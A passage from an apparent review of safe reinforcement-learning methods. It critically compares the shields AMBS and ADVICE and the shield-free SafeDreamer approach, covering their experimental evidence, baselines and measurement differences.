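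These results are much weaker evidence of how much the shield helps. In an earlier study, Goodall and Belardinelli tested a similar shield on *Seaquest* with the previous version of Dreamer, also in a single run. The best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040 with the shield in that study, but rose from 4,860 to 145,550 in the later one. This reversal may be due to chance, or to the studies' different world models and statements of the safety rule. One run of each agent is not enough to tell. The best score also depends on a single episode, so an average over many episodes would be more informative.

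The Lagrangian agent was probably a weak baseline. It used the default settings for Safety Gym, although Atari rewards are on a very different scale. Its penalty weight started at one millionth. Its limit on expected cost was about 9, and a single violation had a cost of 10, so a policy with a 90% chance of one immediate violation would have met the limit. In *Kung-Fu Master*, this agent committed more violations than the agent with no safety training. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the method may need more tuning than AMBS, and a tuned version would have made a fairer comparison.

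The games also favoured the shield. In *Kung-Fu Master*, for example, a violation means losing energy or a life, so an agent that avoids violations can play for longer and collect more points. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that safety and reward were probably aligned in these games and will not always be. The results are therefore little evidence of how much a shield reduces reward in tasks such as those in Safety Gym, where the fastest route is often dangerous.

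The learning algorithm can matter more than the shield. In *Enduro*, unshielded Rainbow and IQN agents both had fewer violations than AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli do not know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game. The algorithm also mattered in *Double Dunk*, where IQN had 79% fewer violations than the unshielded DreamerV3 agent. AMBS had 92% fewer violations than that agent, but only 65% fewer than IQN. A fuller test would add a shield to several kinds of agent.

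Several of the measurements listed above are also missing. The published totals cover only training, and they don't include how often the shield intervened or how many interventions were unnecessary. We also don't know how the learned shield compares with one that has a perfect model, because searching the real emulator before every step would have made training too slow. Researchers could still make this comparison on a sample of saved states or with the finished policies.

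### Shields that do not predict the future

Simulating hundreds of futures before each action is worthwhile only if methods that need less computation do worse. The simplest alternative is a safety critic on its own, which directly estimates the safety violations an action will lead to, so a shield can check the action without simulating anything. But without a world model, the critic has to learn from real outcomes, and violations may be rare. In experiments by Bethell and colleagues, a critic designed to err on the side of caution reduced crashes only slightly, which they attribute to the small number of violations it could learn from.

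The paper's own shield, ADVICE, compares each action with past experience. During the unshielded episodes, it labels an action unsafe if the robot crashes at the next step, and safe if the robot reaches its goal or the action is the first of an episode. It ignores all other actions. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers, then learns to place actions with the same label close together and actions with different labels far apart.

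Before each action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled examples and permits the action if at least four are safe. Otherwise it picks the alternative with the highest expected reward among those that pass the same test. If none passes, the agent takes the original action.

ADVICE also adjusts the required number of safe examples between three and five. It compares *r*, the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a crash, with *d*, the same share for the last 25. The required number rises by one if *r* is above *d* + √(*d*(1 − *d*)) and falls by one if *r* is below *d* − √(*d*(1 − *d*)). If the robot crashed in 10% of the last 25 episodes, these limits are 40% and −20%. Two crashes in the last three episodes would make the shield stricter, but it couldn't become more lenient, because *r* can't be negative. The stated aim is to give a safely behaving agent more freedom, but with this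 formula the shield can relax only when more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash.

In tests with a simulated car and five runs per method, ADVICE had about half as many violations as competing methods once it was active. A shield trained on randomly placed obstacles also cut violations by more than half on a related task, where it could protect the agent from the first episode. Training the shield in a similar environment first, if one is available, is a promising way to avoid the unprotected phase.

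The main weakness of ADVICE is that it learns what is unsafe only from the last action before a crash. It can flag slightly earlier actions if they resemble that one. But in the conveyor-belt example, the step onto the belt looks nothing like the step into the acid, so ADVICE would probably not flag it as unsafe. Tests that vary the delay between a mistake and its consequences would show when prediction is worthwhile. The obstacle courses used for ADVICE do not vary this delay systematically.

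### Safe learning in a world model without a shield

An agent can also use a world model to learn safe behaviour directly, with no separate component that overrides its actions. SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3, much as AMBS does. One version plans before every action. It simulates many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted cost is below a limit and searches among them for the highest reward. If too few are below the limit, it searches for the lowest cost instead. This planning is slow, so another version trains a policy in advance with a Lagrangian penalty, and that policy then acts without planning.

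The researchers tested both versions on five robot tasks with camera images, with five runs each. After 2 million training steps, the version without planning had 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also trains a policy under a cost limit in a world model, and earned a similar reward. Planning worked better among moving obstacles. In a box-pushing task, only the trained policy reliably learned to wedge the robot into a gap in the box, which let it push faster.

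Huang and colleagues report average cost over all of training separately from the cost in ten test episodes of the finished agent. The 94.3% figure refers to the finished agent, so it can't be compared with the AMBS totals, which cover only training. SafeDreamer also limits average cost, not the probability of a violation.

SafeDreamer's results make it harder to argue for shielding. In the Safety Gym experiments described earlier, AMBS roughly halved the violations of a Lagrangian agent built on Dreamer. The second version of SafeDreamer is a similar agent, and its safety cost after training was close to zero. AMBS might therefore have had a smaller advantage, or none, over a stronger Lagrangian agent, although the experiments differed in length and other details.

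*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar approach to driving. It trains its policy on DreamerV3 rollouts with safety estimates, using a fixed dataset. Training therefore causes no real accidents, but a fair count would include any that happened during data collection.

The papers on AMBS, ADVICE and SafeDreamer do not compare these methods with one another, and the comparison of AMBS with RECREG comes from the researchers who developed both. The published numbers aren't directly comparable because the experiments measure safety differently. In the Atari experiments, an agent can commit many violations in one episode. In most of the ADVICE tasks, the first crash ends the episode, so there is at most one. In SafeDreamer's tasks, cost is summed over 1,000 steps. An independent comparison would need to run AMBS, ADVICE and SafeDreamer on the same tasks, with the same labels and equal tuning effort,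 and count violations from the first step of training.
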